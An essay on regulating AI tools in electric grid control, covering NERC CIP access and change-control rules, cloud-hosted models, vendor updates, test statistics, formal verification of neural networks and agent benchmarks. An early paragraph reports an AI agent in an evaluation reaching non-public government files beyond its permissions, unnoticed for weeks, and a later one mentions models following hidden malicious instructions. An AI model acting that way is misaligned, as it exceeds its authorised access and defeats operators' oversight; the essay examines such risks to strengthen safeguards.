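The rules on access are more useful, which may be why FERC cited only those. A utility can give an agent its own account, limit what the account can do, name an employee responsible for it, review its permissions every quarter and shut it off at once. It shouldn't let the agent use an employee's account, because the logs would show the employee's name for actions the agent took. The utility could also check the backgrounds of people who can change the agent's instructions, although some of them may work for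 the vendor.

Access rules can't help much if nobody notices when an agent exceeds its permissions. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent in an internal evaluation gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website with Medicare statistics. OpenAI did not learn of this until August 11, according to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* (2026). Ampyx Cyber argues that a utility would usually know less about a vendor's agent than the developer does. The incident did not involve the power grid, but it suggests that quarterly permission reviews would be far too slow as the main safeguard.

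### AI in the cloud

Many of the most capable language models run on servers owned by their developers or cloud companies. The CIP standards make these models hard to use in important control systems, largely by accident. NERC wrote the original standards for equipment on a company's own premises, and the versions in force don't mention cloud services.

FERC's 2025 report found that companies generally had policies and controls for storing sensitive information in the cloud, but it found problems where cloud services performed security functions. One company ran its door-access system through a cloud service, and another used one to verify the identity of people connecting remotely to protected devices. Neither had a written agreement setting out who was responsible for which protections, and neither could demonstrate compliance with CIP-004 and CIP-010, the standard on managing changes to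 covered systems.

Some compliance problems would have remained even with a better contract. The utility has to show that people with access have passed background checks, but those people may be the cloud provider's employees. It must also record a configuration baseline that includes the operating system, applications and patches, but the provider often hides these details. FERC also thinks a provider is unlikely to let a utility run active security tests on its servers. Some vendors had claimed that their cloud services were CIP compliant when the services met the rule on restricting physical access but the vendors couldn't show that they met other rules.

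All of these difficulties would apply to an AI agent that controlled equipment through a model in the cloud. A utility that connected such an agent to a high- or medium-impact system would struggle to pass an audit, even if the agent worked perfectly. A model that runs on the utility's own computers, such as the one in the National Laboratory of the Rockies' alarm tool, avoids most of these difficulties.

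Fewer requirements apply to low-impact systems, so their operators have more freedom, but a system's rating can change. Suppose a company runs 1,400 megawatts of solar plants from one control centre and uses a cloud-based AI controller. If it takes over a 150-megawatt plant, the centre crosses the 1,500-megawatt threshold and becomes medium impact. The company would then have to meet requirements that its AI controller was not designed for. FERC found that some companies using cloud services had already had this kind of problem.

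NERC is revising the CIP standards so that companies can use cloud services securely. If the revision deals only with ordinary cloud security, it will also remove one of the main obstacles to using language models in grid control, without anyone having decided whether the models are safe for that purpose. NERC should make that decision, either as part of this revision or in a separate project.

### One vendor controlling many small plants

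The 1,500-megawatt threshold is meant to cover control centres that run many small plants, but in 2026 FERC's auditors found two that had escaped it. Each monitored and controlled plants for several registered generator operators. A parent company that wasn't registered with NERC ran one, and a contractor shared by the operators ran the other. None of the operators had a process that considered the plants' combined capacity.

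If a vendor controls 25 solar plants of 80 megawatts each for 25 different owners, a single bad command could shut down 2,000 megawatts. On a grid with 200,000 megawatt-seconds of energy in its rotors, frequency would initially fall by 0.3 hertz per second, twice as fast as after the loss of a 1,000-megawatt plant. FERC didn't say AI contributed to either of the cases it found, but AI could make such arrangements more common by letting a small team control more plants.

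The threshold doesn't work as well if the plants run the same software but don't share a control centre. A vendor could install the same trained model on a local computer at each of the 25 plants, to run without remote control. Each computer could take out only 80 megawatts, so each would be low impact, but a mistake in the model could still affect all the plants at once, as the faulty frequency calculation did in the Blue Cut fire. The vendor's update server might be able to change every copy in one evening, but the vendor isn't a registered entity.

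NERC's 2025 glossary defines a control centre as one or more facilities "hosting operating personnel" who monitor and control the BES in real time, together with the associated data centres. If a vendor replaced its operators with an AI agent in an unstaffed data centre, a literal reader could argue that no control centre existed, so the 1,500-megawatt rule didn't apply. FERC would probably reject this reading, but NERC could easily prevent the argument by defining a control centre by what it controls.

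FERC and NERC are paying more attention to small plants. FERC says it approved CIP-003-11, the revised standard for low-impact systems, to reduce the risk that attackers compromise them (Federal Register, 2026). It says the standard requires better password protection for remote users and the detection of intrusions, partly to limit the damage from coordinated attacks. These measures would make it harder for someone to take over many AI controllers at once, but they wouldn't help if all the controllers made the same mistake without being attacked. NERC's compliance plan for 2027 includes the aggregation of control under its security priorities, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan* (2026), so auditors will probably look for more arrangements like the two that FERC found.

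### Local distribution and New York's audit

Section 215 excludes facilities used in local distribution, which leaves many possible uses of AI largely to the states. A utility might use AI to switch local circuits after a storm, control home batteries or decide when electric cars charge. Mistakes on one neighbourhood's network usually don't harm the wider grid. But an AI system that switched off a million car chargers at once could disturb frequency across an interconnection, and federal rules might not cover that system.

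The AI inventory that New York ordered in September 2026 covers every use of AI at 12 utilities, including Con Edison and National Grid, and in that respect goes further than the CIP standards. These uses include facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service, according to *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026). *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that regulators saw new risks to critical infrastructure in the increasing use of AI.

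By November 16, unless they received an extension, the utilities had to describe each AI system, its purpose and the level of human oversight. They also had to submit their policies on testing AI before deployment, checking its output and overriding it. The answers should show which tools the utilities regard as advisory and how people check them. NERC has no equivalent list, although several of the utilities also own parts of the BES. New York regulators may therefore learn more than NERC about advisory AI in the state's control rooms.

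The commission plans to review the utilities' practices in light of their legal duty to provide safe and reliable service. The order doesn't set a technical test for AI systems or require the utilities to get approval before using them. Arizona is at an earlier stage. One of its utility commissioners opened an inquiry in March 2026 into how utilities use AI in areas such as forecasting, storm response and plant operations, and its commission scheduled a workshop for October.

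An inventory also goes out of date as utilities add tools and vendors update models. Dennis Dibari, who presented the New York order for the state's Department of Public Service, called the inventory "step zero" and said he would propose requiring updates as new uses emerge. The commission's chair, Rory Christian, said utilities would report twice a year, but the order requires only the two filings due in November.

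## Change control when the software is a trained model

Vendors and utilities change AI tools often, and an inventory can't show whether a change was safe. CIP-010, the standard on configuration changes, requires utilities to approve and check changes to important control systems. But a trained model can start giving different answers without triggering any of these steps.

### What CIP-010 requires now

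CIP-010-4, the version in force, applies to high- and medium-impact BES Cyber Systems and to the equipment that guards them or shares their network. For each device or group of devices, the utility must keep a configuration baseline. NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024), a draft of the next version that also shows the text it replaces, gives the five items in the baseline:

- the operating system and its version, or the firmware on devices that have no separate operating system
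- commercial and open-source applications that the utility installed on purpose, with their versions
- custom software
- network ports that other devices can reach
- security patches

Custom software can include scripts that a utility's staff wrote for their own use, according to NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024).

If a change would alter the baseline, the utility has to follow these steps:

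1. Someone with authority approves the change, and staff work out which security controls it could affect.
2. Staff check that new software really comes from the vendor and that nobody has tampered with it, if the vendor offers a way to do this.
3. For high-impact systems, staff try out the change first where technically feasible, usually in a test environment, and record how that environment differs from the real one.
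4. After the change, staff verify that the affected security controls still work.
5. They update the baseline within 30 days.

CIP-010 also requires utilities to check their high-impact systems for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days. It exempts low-impact systems, so it wouldn't apply to an AI controller at a typical solar plant.

The tests in steps 3 and 4 cover only cybersecurity. A utility that installs a new dispatch model has to show that its firewall rules, passwords and logs still work, but it doesn't have to show that the model chooses the right power plants. That limit is reasonable for a cybersecurity standard. A separate NERC standard, PRC-027, requires a process for developing relay settings that work properly together, but NERC has no equivalent for the parameters of a trained model.

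### The version approved in March 2026

CIP-010-5, which FERC approved along with the other virtualisation standards, no longer requires a baseline. Programs in a virtualised control centre can move between servers, so a list of what is installed on each server soon goes out of date. NERC's drafters also thought that the old rule made utilities spend too much effort documenting past changes. Utilities can still keep baselines if they find them useful.

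Under the new version, a utility must authorise changes that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls". The utility defines which changes these are, but NERC's examples include software updates and new settings for network access, logging or passwords. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) lets companies switch to the new version before the 2028 deadline, starting six months after the order took effect. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the effective date as May 26, so the first companies could have switched in late November 2026.

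The rule covers only the behaviour of security controls, which limits its advantage for AI over a list of installed software. Retraining a demand forecaster may change its forecasts greatly without changing any firewall rules. A model that detects intruders is itself a security control, so a utility might need to authorise its retraining but not the retraining of a dispatch model.

Even for the intrusion detector, CIP-010-5 doesn't settle whether new weights (the parameters that a model learns in training) fall under change control. NERC's drafters exclude regular updates to the virus signatures that antivirus software looks for, arguing that a new signature doesn't change how the control behaves. A vendor could say the same about new weights, since they are also data that a program loads. The comparison is weak because a new signature mostly adds a threat to a list, while new weights can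 change every answer the model gives.

### When is it still the same model?

The output y of an AI system depends on more than its input x:

y = f(x; w, p, T)

Here w stands for the weights, p for the prompt (the standing instructions given to a language model) and T for the tools and data sources the model can use. The software that runs the model determines f. CIP-010-4's baseline mostly records this software, so two systems with identical baselines can respond differently to the same input.

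| What changes | Does CIP-010-4 require approval? | Does CIP-010-5? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Only if they arrive as a new software version or count as custom software | Only if the change affects a security control |
| Training data | No | No |
| Prompt | Probably not | Probably not |
| Connected tools | If they need new software or a new open port | Also if they change network access or login methods |
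| Vendor's update to software on the utility's server | Yes | Usually |
| Vendor's update to a model on its own server | Usually not | Usually not |

A model's weights are normally stored in a file separate from the program that loads them. An engineer could replace that file without changing the program's version number. An auditor might argue that the file is custom software, but the utility could reasonably disagree because the file contains numbers rather than instructions. The monitoring rule in the new version of the standard has the same weakness, because its drafters meant it to detect changes to executable code.

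Bad training data can damage a model well before anyone approves it for use. Suppose a broken meter records zero demand for three weeks and an engineer retrains a forecaster on those readings. The training computer may be outside the CIP standards, and the manager who approves the new model may never look at the data. Some models also keep learning while in use, so their weights could change every hour. CIP-010-5 allows a utility to authorise a system that makes changes automatically instead of approving each change. A utility could therefore approve a continuously learning model's retraining program once and never examine what it produces.

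A prompt can be even easier to change. If someone replaces "recommend the cheapest plan" with "recommend the plan that leaves the most reserve", the advice may change completely. The prompt may be a few lines in a settings file or a text box on the vendor's website, and neither is clearly among the five baseline items. A utility could treat prompts as custom software, and probably should.

Connecting an agent to a new tool is more likely to trigger the rules, especially if the tool requires a new program or port. But a vendor can add a function to a service the agent already uses, over a connection that is already open. The baseline then stays the same, although the access rules in CIP-004 may apply.

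### A hosted model changes overnight

Suppose a utility has an assistant that recommends switching actions to operators in a high-impact control centre. The utility has classified the assistant's server as part of a BES Cyber System, so the strictest rules apply. The server sends grid data to a language model on the vendor's computers and displays the reply. The vendor then replaces the model with a newer one but keeps the product name.

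Ampyx Cyber points out that a vendor's model update can leave every item in the CIP-010-4 baseline unchanged. If the utility's server still has the same operating system, applications, custom software, ports and patches, the utility doesn't have to approve, test or verify the change. Its next 35-day check won't detect the update either, because the server still matches the baseline. The result under CIP-010-5 is probably the same, since no security control on the utility's side has changed.

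If the vendor's computers were themselves part of the BES Cyber System, the utility would have to manage changes to them too, and would face all the compliance problems that cloud services bring. GE Vernova, which makes grid equipment and software, asked FERC to address cloud deployment in its virtualisation order. FERC declined because the subject was outside the proceeding's scope.

CIP-013, the supply chain standard, requires a utility to have a plan for managing the cybersecurity risks of what it buys. When it procures a product, its process must address six subjects:

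- the vendor's notices of security incidents
- coordination of the response to them
- notices that a vendor's employee should no longer have access
- disclosure of known vulnerabilities
- checks that software is genuine and unaltered
- control of the vendor's remote access

A manager must approve the plan at least every 15 months.

CIP-013 doesn't require the vendor to announce the overnight update, because the update isn't a security incident or a vulnerability and the utility hasn't bought anything new. The vendor isn't a registered entity in any case. CIP-013 also doesn't dictate contract terms or require a utility to renegotiate existing contracts.

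Coverage would be even weaker if the utility had classified the server only as a Protected Cyber Asset, because CIP-013 doesn't currently apply to those assets. In September 2025 FERC ordered NERC to extend the supply chain standards to them, with revisions due 18 months after the order took effect. The extension should close that gap, but it won't by itself make vendors report changes in a model's behaviour.

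Nobody is required to check whether the new model gives worse advice than the old one. The vendor may have tested it thoroughly on programming and general knowledge but not on switching problems. If the assistant makes 200 recommendations a day and the harmful share rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, operators will receive an average of one harmful recommendation every day instead of one every five days. A careful operator might notice within a few weeks, but nobody has to count the harmful recommendations, and the utility could pass an audit without doing so.

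Unexpected changes can also come from sources other than hosted models. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* describes a vendor turning on a new feature in a product that a utility approved two years earlier, and an employee connecting an approved tool to another data source. Either change may bypass the utility's approval process.

### Frozen versions, hashes and repeated tests

The simplest remedy is to freeze the model. A utility can run a fixed copy on its own computers, or pay a vendor to keep one version available, and switch to another version only after testing it. Freezing the model makes past test results much more useful, but a frozen forecaster will get worse as the grid changes. Vendors also retire old models, and a utility using one needs enough warning to test its replacement.

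A utility can check whether a model file has changed by comparing hashes, which are short strings computed from the file's contents. Altering even one weight almost certainly produces a different hash. The utility should also hash the prompt, the list of tools and the other settings, because the weights alone don't fix the system's behaviour. CIP-010 already requires a related check on new software, but it is meant to catch counterfeits and tampering, so a vendor's deliberate update would pass even if it made the model worse. With a hosted model, the utility can't compute the model file's hash and has to trust the vendor's version label.

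Rerunning a fixed set of test cases works for hosted models too. The utility could save 500 past situations, have engineers agree on acceptable responses, and run the set after every announced change and once a day in case the vendor made an unannounced one. A model can score higher overall and still make new mistakes. If the old model got 480 cases right and the new one gets 485, the new one might have fixed 17 old mistakes and made 12 new ones. Engineers should look at those 12 before anyone uses the model, particularly if they include emergencies.

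Language models can give different answers to the same question, so each test case needs several runs. A vendor that sees the cases could train its next model on them, which would make the score misleading, so the utility should withhold some cases from the vendor and save them for testing major updates. Dangerous failures may be rare, which makes it harder to decide how many cases the utility needs.

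NERC's standards already include the idea of a behavioural baseline. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* (2025) contrasts the configuration baseline in CIP-010-4 with the concept behind CIP-015-1, under which utilities look for unusual activity on their internal networks. That monitoring might detect a model that contacts a new server, but it wouldn't detect one that sends worse advice over the usual connection. NERC could extend the same idea from network traffic to a model's answers.

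A utility's contract has to require the vendor to announce changes in advance, identify each version and keep the previous one ready in case the utility has to go back to it. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) warns that a utility may need a vendor's documents overnight during an audit. Its list of contract terms covers security, access and liability but not notice of changes in a model's behaviour. Ampyx Cyber recommends contract terms that require notice of new vendor features. For model updates, it suggests that utilities keep a record of the model's ID, version date, release notes and test results, and of any decision to return to the old version.

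A large utility can probably get such terms from a company that sells grid software. It may have much less success with the developer of a general-purpose language model, for which one utility is a tiny customer. NERC could help by writing a requirement for utilities, such as a ban on using a hosted model for certain tasks unless the vendor provides a fixed version and advance notice of changes. Vendors that wanted the business would then have a reason to offer both.

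### Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem with medical devices. A company that sells software for reading brain scans may want to retrain it regularly, but a significant change to a device can require a new FDA review. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without another application.

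In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts. The company describes the specific changes it intends to make, sets out a protocol for making them, and assesses their benefits and risks, including how the changes could affect one another. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update. A plan for the brain scan software might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the software found at least as many strokes in a fixed test set as before. It wouldn't let the company add tumour detection, because the device has to stay within its intended use.

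This approach would suit a demand forecaster. A utility's plan could allow monthly retraining with the same inputs and the same type of model. The new version would have to match the original's average error on days that engineers had kept out of the training data, and do nearly as well as the original on the coldest and hottest of those days. It would then run beside the old version for two weeks before replacing it. Any other change, such as a new data source, would need separate approval.

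Each update should be compared with the version the utility originally approved, not with the previous version. If each update may have an error up to 5% higher than the one before, ten updates could raise the error by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) without any update breaking the rule.

Such a plan is much harder to write for a general-purpose language model. The utility doesn't know what the developer will change, and a new model may differ from the old one in many ways unrelated to the grid. A plan could still accept any version that passes a fixed set of tests on one limited task, such as summarising alarms. This would be a much weaker safeguard than the FDA's because it would limit only the model's results on those tests, not the changes to the model.

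The FDA regulates the manufacturer and reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, while NERC regulates the utility and doesn't approve products. A utility could write its own plan limiting how a model's decisions may change, and auditors could check whether its updates followed the plan, but no independent expert would have judged whether the limits made sense. That would still be a clear improvement on the current rules, which don't require any such limits.

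### Would strict control delay security fixes?

Vendors and utilities could object that these change-control requirements make the grid less safe. Attackers can exploit a known flaw while a utility completes the paperwork for a fix, and a better model doesn't help until it is approved. The concern is reasonable, especially for utilities with few staff who understand AI.

The tests needn't take long, as a computer can usually run a few hundred cases in hours. By comparison, under CIP-007 utilities have up to 35 days to evaluate a new security patch and another 35 to install it or plan some other protection. CIP-010-5 sensibly sets no deadline for authorisation, so a utility can make an urgent change to keep the grid reliable and get approval afterwards. A rule on AI could allow the same, as long as someone reran the tests soon after the change.

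Fast security updates can also cause failures. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update was a data file, not a new version of the program, so it reached even customers who had chosen to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike later gave customers more control over such files. The episode is a good reason not to exempt a model's weights from change control on the grounds that they are only data.

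Many fixes don't involve the model's weights. A vendor can repair the program that runs the model, and the utility can install that repair under the ordinary rules for patches. A flaw in the model itself, such as a tendency to follow malicious instructions hidden in a document, is harder to fix. The vendor may have to retrain the model, which could also affect its advice on switching. The utility could turn the assistant off, or remove its access to outside documents, until the new version has passed its tests. Turning it off only works if operators can still run the grid without it, so a utility should practise doing that beforehand.

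## Why trained models are harder to test than conventional software

Change control relies on tests, but a passed test is weaker evidence about a trained model than about a relay. Most of the forecasting models and controllers that grid companies use or study give the same output whenever they receive the same input, so randomness, a common explanation, doesn't apply to them. It does apply to many language models, which may answer the same question differently each time.

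Many trained models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. In the most common design, each neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it isn't. Because this is ordinary arithmetic, the network is deterministic: it gives the same output for the same input as long as nobody changes the weights. It is hard to test because it lacks other properties that people tend to confuse with determinism.

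### Determinism and four other properties

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) defines a system as deterministic if identical inputs and settings produce identical outputs. A neural network with fixed weights normally meets this definition. On some chips, though, the order of additions varies, which changes the rounding and can occasionally change a very close decision. Language models usually pick each word at random, using probabilities the network calculates. A developer can turn off this randomness, but a hosted model's output may still vary slightly with the other requests its server is processing.

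A specification is complete if it states which outputs are acceptable for every input the system might receive. Some trained models have one, such as a neural network that judges whether the grid would survive the loss of any one line. A conventional program can calculate the right answer in each case, though more slowly. No program can do this for a demand forecaster, because nobody knows tomorrow's demand. An instruction to summarise alarms usefully specifies even less about which outputs are acceptable.

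Traceability means that an engineer can follow each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. If a conventional dispatch program must never overload line B, an engineer can find that constraint in the code. A neural network has no single part that implements such a requirement. Even a small network with four inputs, three layers of 50 neurons and two outputs has about 5,300 weights, and most of them can affect any answer.

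Good results at tested points are weaker evidence of good results between them for a neural network than for a simple conventional device. An overcurrent relay that trips at 1,000 amps and at 1,200 will almost certainly trip at 1,100. A neural network usually gives sensible answers between its test points too, but it can have small regions of inputs where its answers are wrong. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) reports one such region in a network that judged whether a small test grid was safe. The network correctly rated one operating state as safe, but lowering four generators' outputs by half a percent of their range made it wrongly rate the new state as unsafe.

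Explainability means that a person can get an accurate account of why the system produced an output. A language model will explain any answer on request, but the explanation may have little to do with how the model reached the answer. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) doesn't count agents' explanations toward their scores, because a persuasive argument for a relay setting doesn't make the setting correct.

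| Property | Conventional software | Neural network with fixed weights | AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic | Usually | Usually | Often not |
| Complete specification | Often, with gaps | For some narrow tasks | Rarely |
| Traceable to code | Yes, if developers keep records | No | Only the conventional software around the model |
| Predictable on unseen inputs | Mostly | Only where someone has proved it | No |
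| Explainable | Usually | To a limited extent | Explanations are fluent but may be wrong |

Conventional software can be hard to test too. FirstEnergy's alarm program was not fully deterministic, because it had a race condition that depended on timing. Trashchenkov found a different kind of error in his own checking program, which scored AI agents on locating a faulted section of line from sensors that detect fault current. The program placed one sensor on the wrong side of the fault, but its self-checks passed because the reference answers came from the same code. He discovered the error only because three agents all gave the same correct answer and the program marked it wrong. A utility that uses a conventional program to check an AI system should therefore test that program against answers from a separate source.

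### How many clean tests it takes

As with audit samples, a system that fails with probability p on each trial has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of passing n independent trials in a row. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes a series of independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 divided by the number of trials. A model that passes 300 trials could therefore still fail once in every 100. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if the model fails once.

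The rule applies to conventional software too. GE's alarm program ran for three million hours without a failure, which supports a failure rate below about one per million hours. But 100 control rooms running all year total 876,000 hours, so a bug at that rate would still cause a failure in one of them nearly once a year.

Trials also have to be independent. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos tested language models on a simulation of the Greek transmission grid, with a layer of conventional software that blocks forbidden actions. The layer's four rules held in all 1,416 runs of one study, and they report an approximate 95% lower bound of 99.8% on how often the rules hold, in line with the 3/n rule. However, the runs came from four language models each attempting the same 118 tasks three times. If the repeats add little new information, the number of independent trials is closer to 118, and the failure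 rate could be as high as 2.5%. The rules are probably much more reliable than that, but the reason to think so is that they are enforced by conventional code, which engineers can inspect.

### Why simulated cases count for less

A computer can run 30,000 simulated cases overnight, so the numbers look easy to reach. But test designers often produce that many cases by varying a much smaller set. If each original has m variants, and ρ measures how closely the results within a group go together (from 0 to 1), the effective number of trials is roughly

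n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 300 historical days, 100 variants of each and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 between variants of the same day, the 30,000 cases provide about as much evidence as 600 independent ones. They can support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 200, whereas 30,000 independent cases could support 1 in 10,000. Data from real operation have the same weakness. A model that runs every five minutes makes 30,000 decisions in 104 days, but the weather and the lines in service barely change from one decision to the next.

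The mix of cases matters as well. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates failure rates separately for each kind of task and then weights them by how often each kind is likely to occur:

P(failure) = Σ wᵢpᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of cases of kind i and pᵢ is the failure rate on them. A low overall rate can hide a disaster. If one case in 100,000 is an emergency and the model gets every emergency wrong, a random test of 30,000 cases will include no emergencies about 74% of the time, and the model could pass with a perfect score.

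Testers should therefore set a separate requirement for emergencies, but showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 would take about 300 of them, all different. No utility has that many blackouts to draw on. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) notes that some high-impact tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a career.

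Most test emergencies must therefore come from a simulator, which can repeat the same error in every test, as planners' models of solar plants did before the Blue Cut fire. A controller trained and tested in such a simulator could pass every test and still respond wrongly to a real fault.

Searching for failures works better than waiting for them to appear. In *Neural Decentralized Conditions for Power System Stability Analysis* (2026), researchers trained networks to judge grid stability, then sampled many cases to find ones in which the networks' conditions held but the grid was unstable. They added those cases to the training data, retrained the networks and repeated the process until they found no more. They then tested the networks on a much larger set of new cases. This step is necessary because a model's success on failures it has trained on is weak evidence of how it will handle failures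 nobody has found. Even the larger test gives only an estimated probability rather than a proof.

### How a changing grid dates the result

All these estimates describe the grid that supplied the test cases, and the grid can change in two ways. New kinds of input may appear, such as a heatwave hotter than any on record, or the right answer to a familiar input may change. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes one cause of the second change, which is that California's "duck curve", the midday dip in the demand left over after solar power, keeps getting deeper. A forecasting model trained on sunny April days from five years ago would now get that demand wrong in the same weather.

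Changes to the grid limit how much a longer test can help. A model that makes one decision a day would need 82 years to complete 30,000 real trials, and by then hardly any of the original grid would be left. Shorter tests reflect the current grid better but can't rule out rare failures.

A utility can reduce the problem by comparing each new input with the range it tested and switching to a conventional method when an input falls outside that range. This check is harder when the model has hundreds of inputs, because each reading can be within its tested range while the combination is new. The utility also needs to repeat its tests as the grid changes, even if the model stays the same.

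### Proving what a neural network will do

Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a given range instead of testing a sample. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis believed their 2019 work was the first to apply it to neural networks in power systems. Their networks took generator outputs and similar quantities as inputs, calculated one score for "safe" and another for "unsafe", and gave the answer with the higher score.

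To check the area around an operating state that the network rates as safe, they solved the problem

minimise y₁ − y₂ over every x within a distance ε of that state

If the minimum is above zero, no input in that area can change the answer to "unsafe". An optimisation program can find the minimum because each neuron is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output that varies linearly with its inputs. The program can represent whether a neuron is on or off with a variable equal to 0 or 1. A network of 150 neurons has up to 2¹⁵⁰ combinations of on and off, but the program can usually rule out huge groups at once.

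Checking a neural network quickly becomes harder as the grid and the network grow. On a test grid with nine buses (points where lines, generators and customers connect), the neural network had three layers of 50 neurons, and checks around individual states took 5.5 seconds on average. On a 162-bus grid, with 17 inputs and four layers of 100 neurons, the checking program had found no solution after 50 minutes. When the researchers removed 80% of the weights and retrained the network, the same check took 22 seconds.

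These proofs show what the network will answer, which may not be correct. On the nine-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis proved that one network would answer "safe" throughout a region that turned out to be slightly larger than the truly safe one. The proof was sound, but it meant the network would call some unsafe points near the region's edge safe. Proving that a network is right also requires a mathematical description of the correct answer.

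Accuracy scores can mislead when nearly all the test cases have the same answer. The network for a 14-bus grid scored 99.8% on its test, but only 15 of the 1,500 test cases were safe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 99%. In the hardest experiment, on the 162-bus grid with uncertain wind and demand, the network rated 609 of 13,944 unsafe cases as safe.

By 2025 researchers could verify neural networks that solve a version of the dispatch problem. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) covers grids of 57 to 793 buses and neural networks of up to three layers of 250 neurons. Its verification tool calculates linear upper and lower bounds on a neural network's output and divides the problem into smaller parts when the bounds are too loose. The tool then gives a maximum for how far the neural network could exceed the grid's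 voltage, line and generator limits.

Two versions of the largest network were trained, one in the ordinary way and one with an extra penalty for bad worst cases. In 5,000 test cases, the ordinary version never exceeded a voltage limit by more than 1% of normal voltage, while the other exceeded one by 5%. But the proven ceiling on how far the voltage could exceed a limit was 5,300% of normal voltage for the ordinary version, against 35% for the version with the penalty. Neither ceiling was observed in practice, and the true worst cases may be much milder. A utility that relied on the test alone would still have chosen the network with no meaningful guarantee.

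A possible voltage error of 35% is still far too large for a real grid, as Giraud and colleagues partly acknowledge. The proof also assumes that the grid's layout is fixed and that every customer load is between 60% and 100% of its nominal value, but Texas demand reached 121% of a typical winter peak during the 2021 freeze. The proof covers only the limits that the researchers chose to check. On the largest grid, the version with the penalty matched only about 85% of demand at individual buses on average, though the total was nearly right.

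Researchers have had to settle for weaker tests on larger grids. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) uses formal proofs for small grids but only sampled tests for medium-sized ones, because the proofs require too much computation. It argues that success on both makes a guarantee for the medium-sized grids almost certain, but this does not prove that the guarantee holds.

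*Hyperlyve* (2026) gives exact proofs that a system with a neural controller will return to its target after a disturbance, from any starting point in a defined region. It divides the network into regions in which each neuron stays either on or off, and does so more than 150 times faster than competing tools. The paper also shows that the general problem is co-NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for every network.

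An annual contest also provides independent comparisons of verification tools, which a certifier could use to decide which tools to trust. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers ran every tool on standard hardware.

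None of this is close to working for a whole language model, partly because of size. The largest network in the 793-bus study had 750 neurons in its hidden layers, while Kimi K2.5, a language model that Trashchenkov tested, has about a trillion parameters. Another obstacle is that nobody has a mathematical definition of a good alarm summary.

### How AI agents perform on grid tasks

Testers have to rely on sample tasks for trained models, and the 2026 results range from nearly perfect to poor. Trashchenkov's benchmark has 41 kinds of task, including relay settings, fault currents and dispatch. Conventional programs check each answer by recalculating the physics. On newly generated cases, OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, gave a workable answer to all 41, and so did the Cursor agent. By the 3/n rule, a perfect score on 41 cases is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 7%. The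 cases also used grids of only a few buses.

Cheaper models did much worse, and cost and data rules may lead utilities to use them. Four such models averaged between 0.66 and 0.93 out of 1 with one set of agent software, but GLM-4.6 dropped from 0.78 to 0.44 with another. One answer gave a fault current a thousand times too small. A utility therefore learns little from a language model's score unless it runs the model with the same software used in the test.

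Agents have more trouble with searches. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four language models could find the 20 most dangerous double outages among the 1,035 possible on a 39-bus grid, using at most 80 simulations. GPT-5.5 did best, finding 30% of them on average. A simple rule, to check the pairs of lines carrying the most power first, found 52%, and the agents had a tool that ranked pairs this way. GPT-5.5's results also varied widely across the eight versions of the grid, so a single good run would have been misleading.

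Models are also weak at combining evidence. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 questions about 761 simulated pieces of equipment, allowing up to 50 tool calls and five minutes per question. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 74.2% overall. It scored at least 85% in the two categories about single devices but only 48.7% in the category that compared several. Kimi K3 found more of the evidence for these comparisons than any other model but got only 2.7% of them right. AI companies have since released stronger models, so these scores are probably out of date, but it is still worth testing whether any new model correctly uses the evidence it finds.

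Agents do better when conventional software does the calculations. *GridMind* (2025) reports that agents using different language models reached consistent solutions when they passed the mathematics to a standard solver. In the Greek grid tests, the main model completed 93.7% of its tasks under a similar arrangement. At that rate, if failures were independent, it would have only a 52% chance of completing ten tasks in a row.

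Some high scores measure very little. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) reports a 100% success rate for four agents that help restore power on a 118-bus grid. Success here means that another program could read the agents' output. That is useful to know, but a correctly formatted plan can still energise the wrong line.

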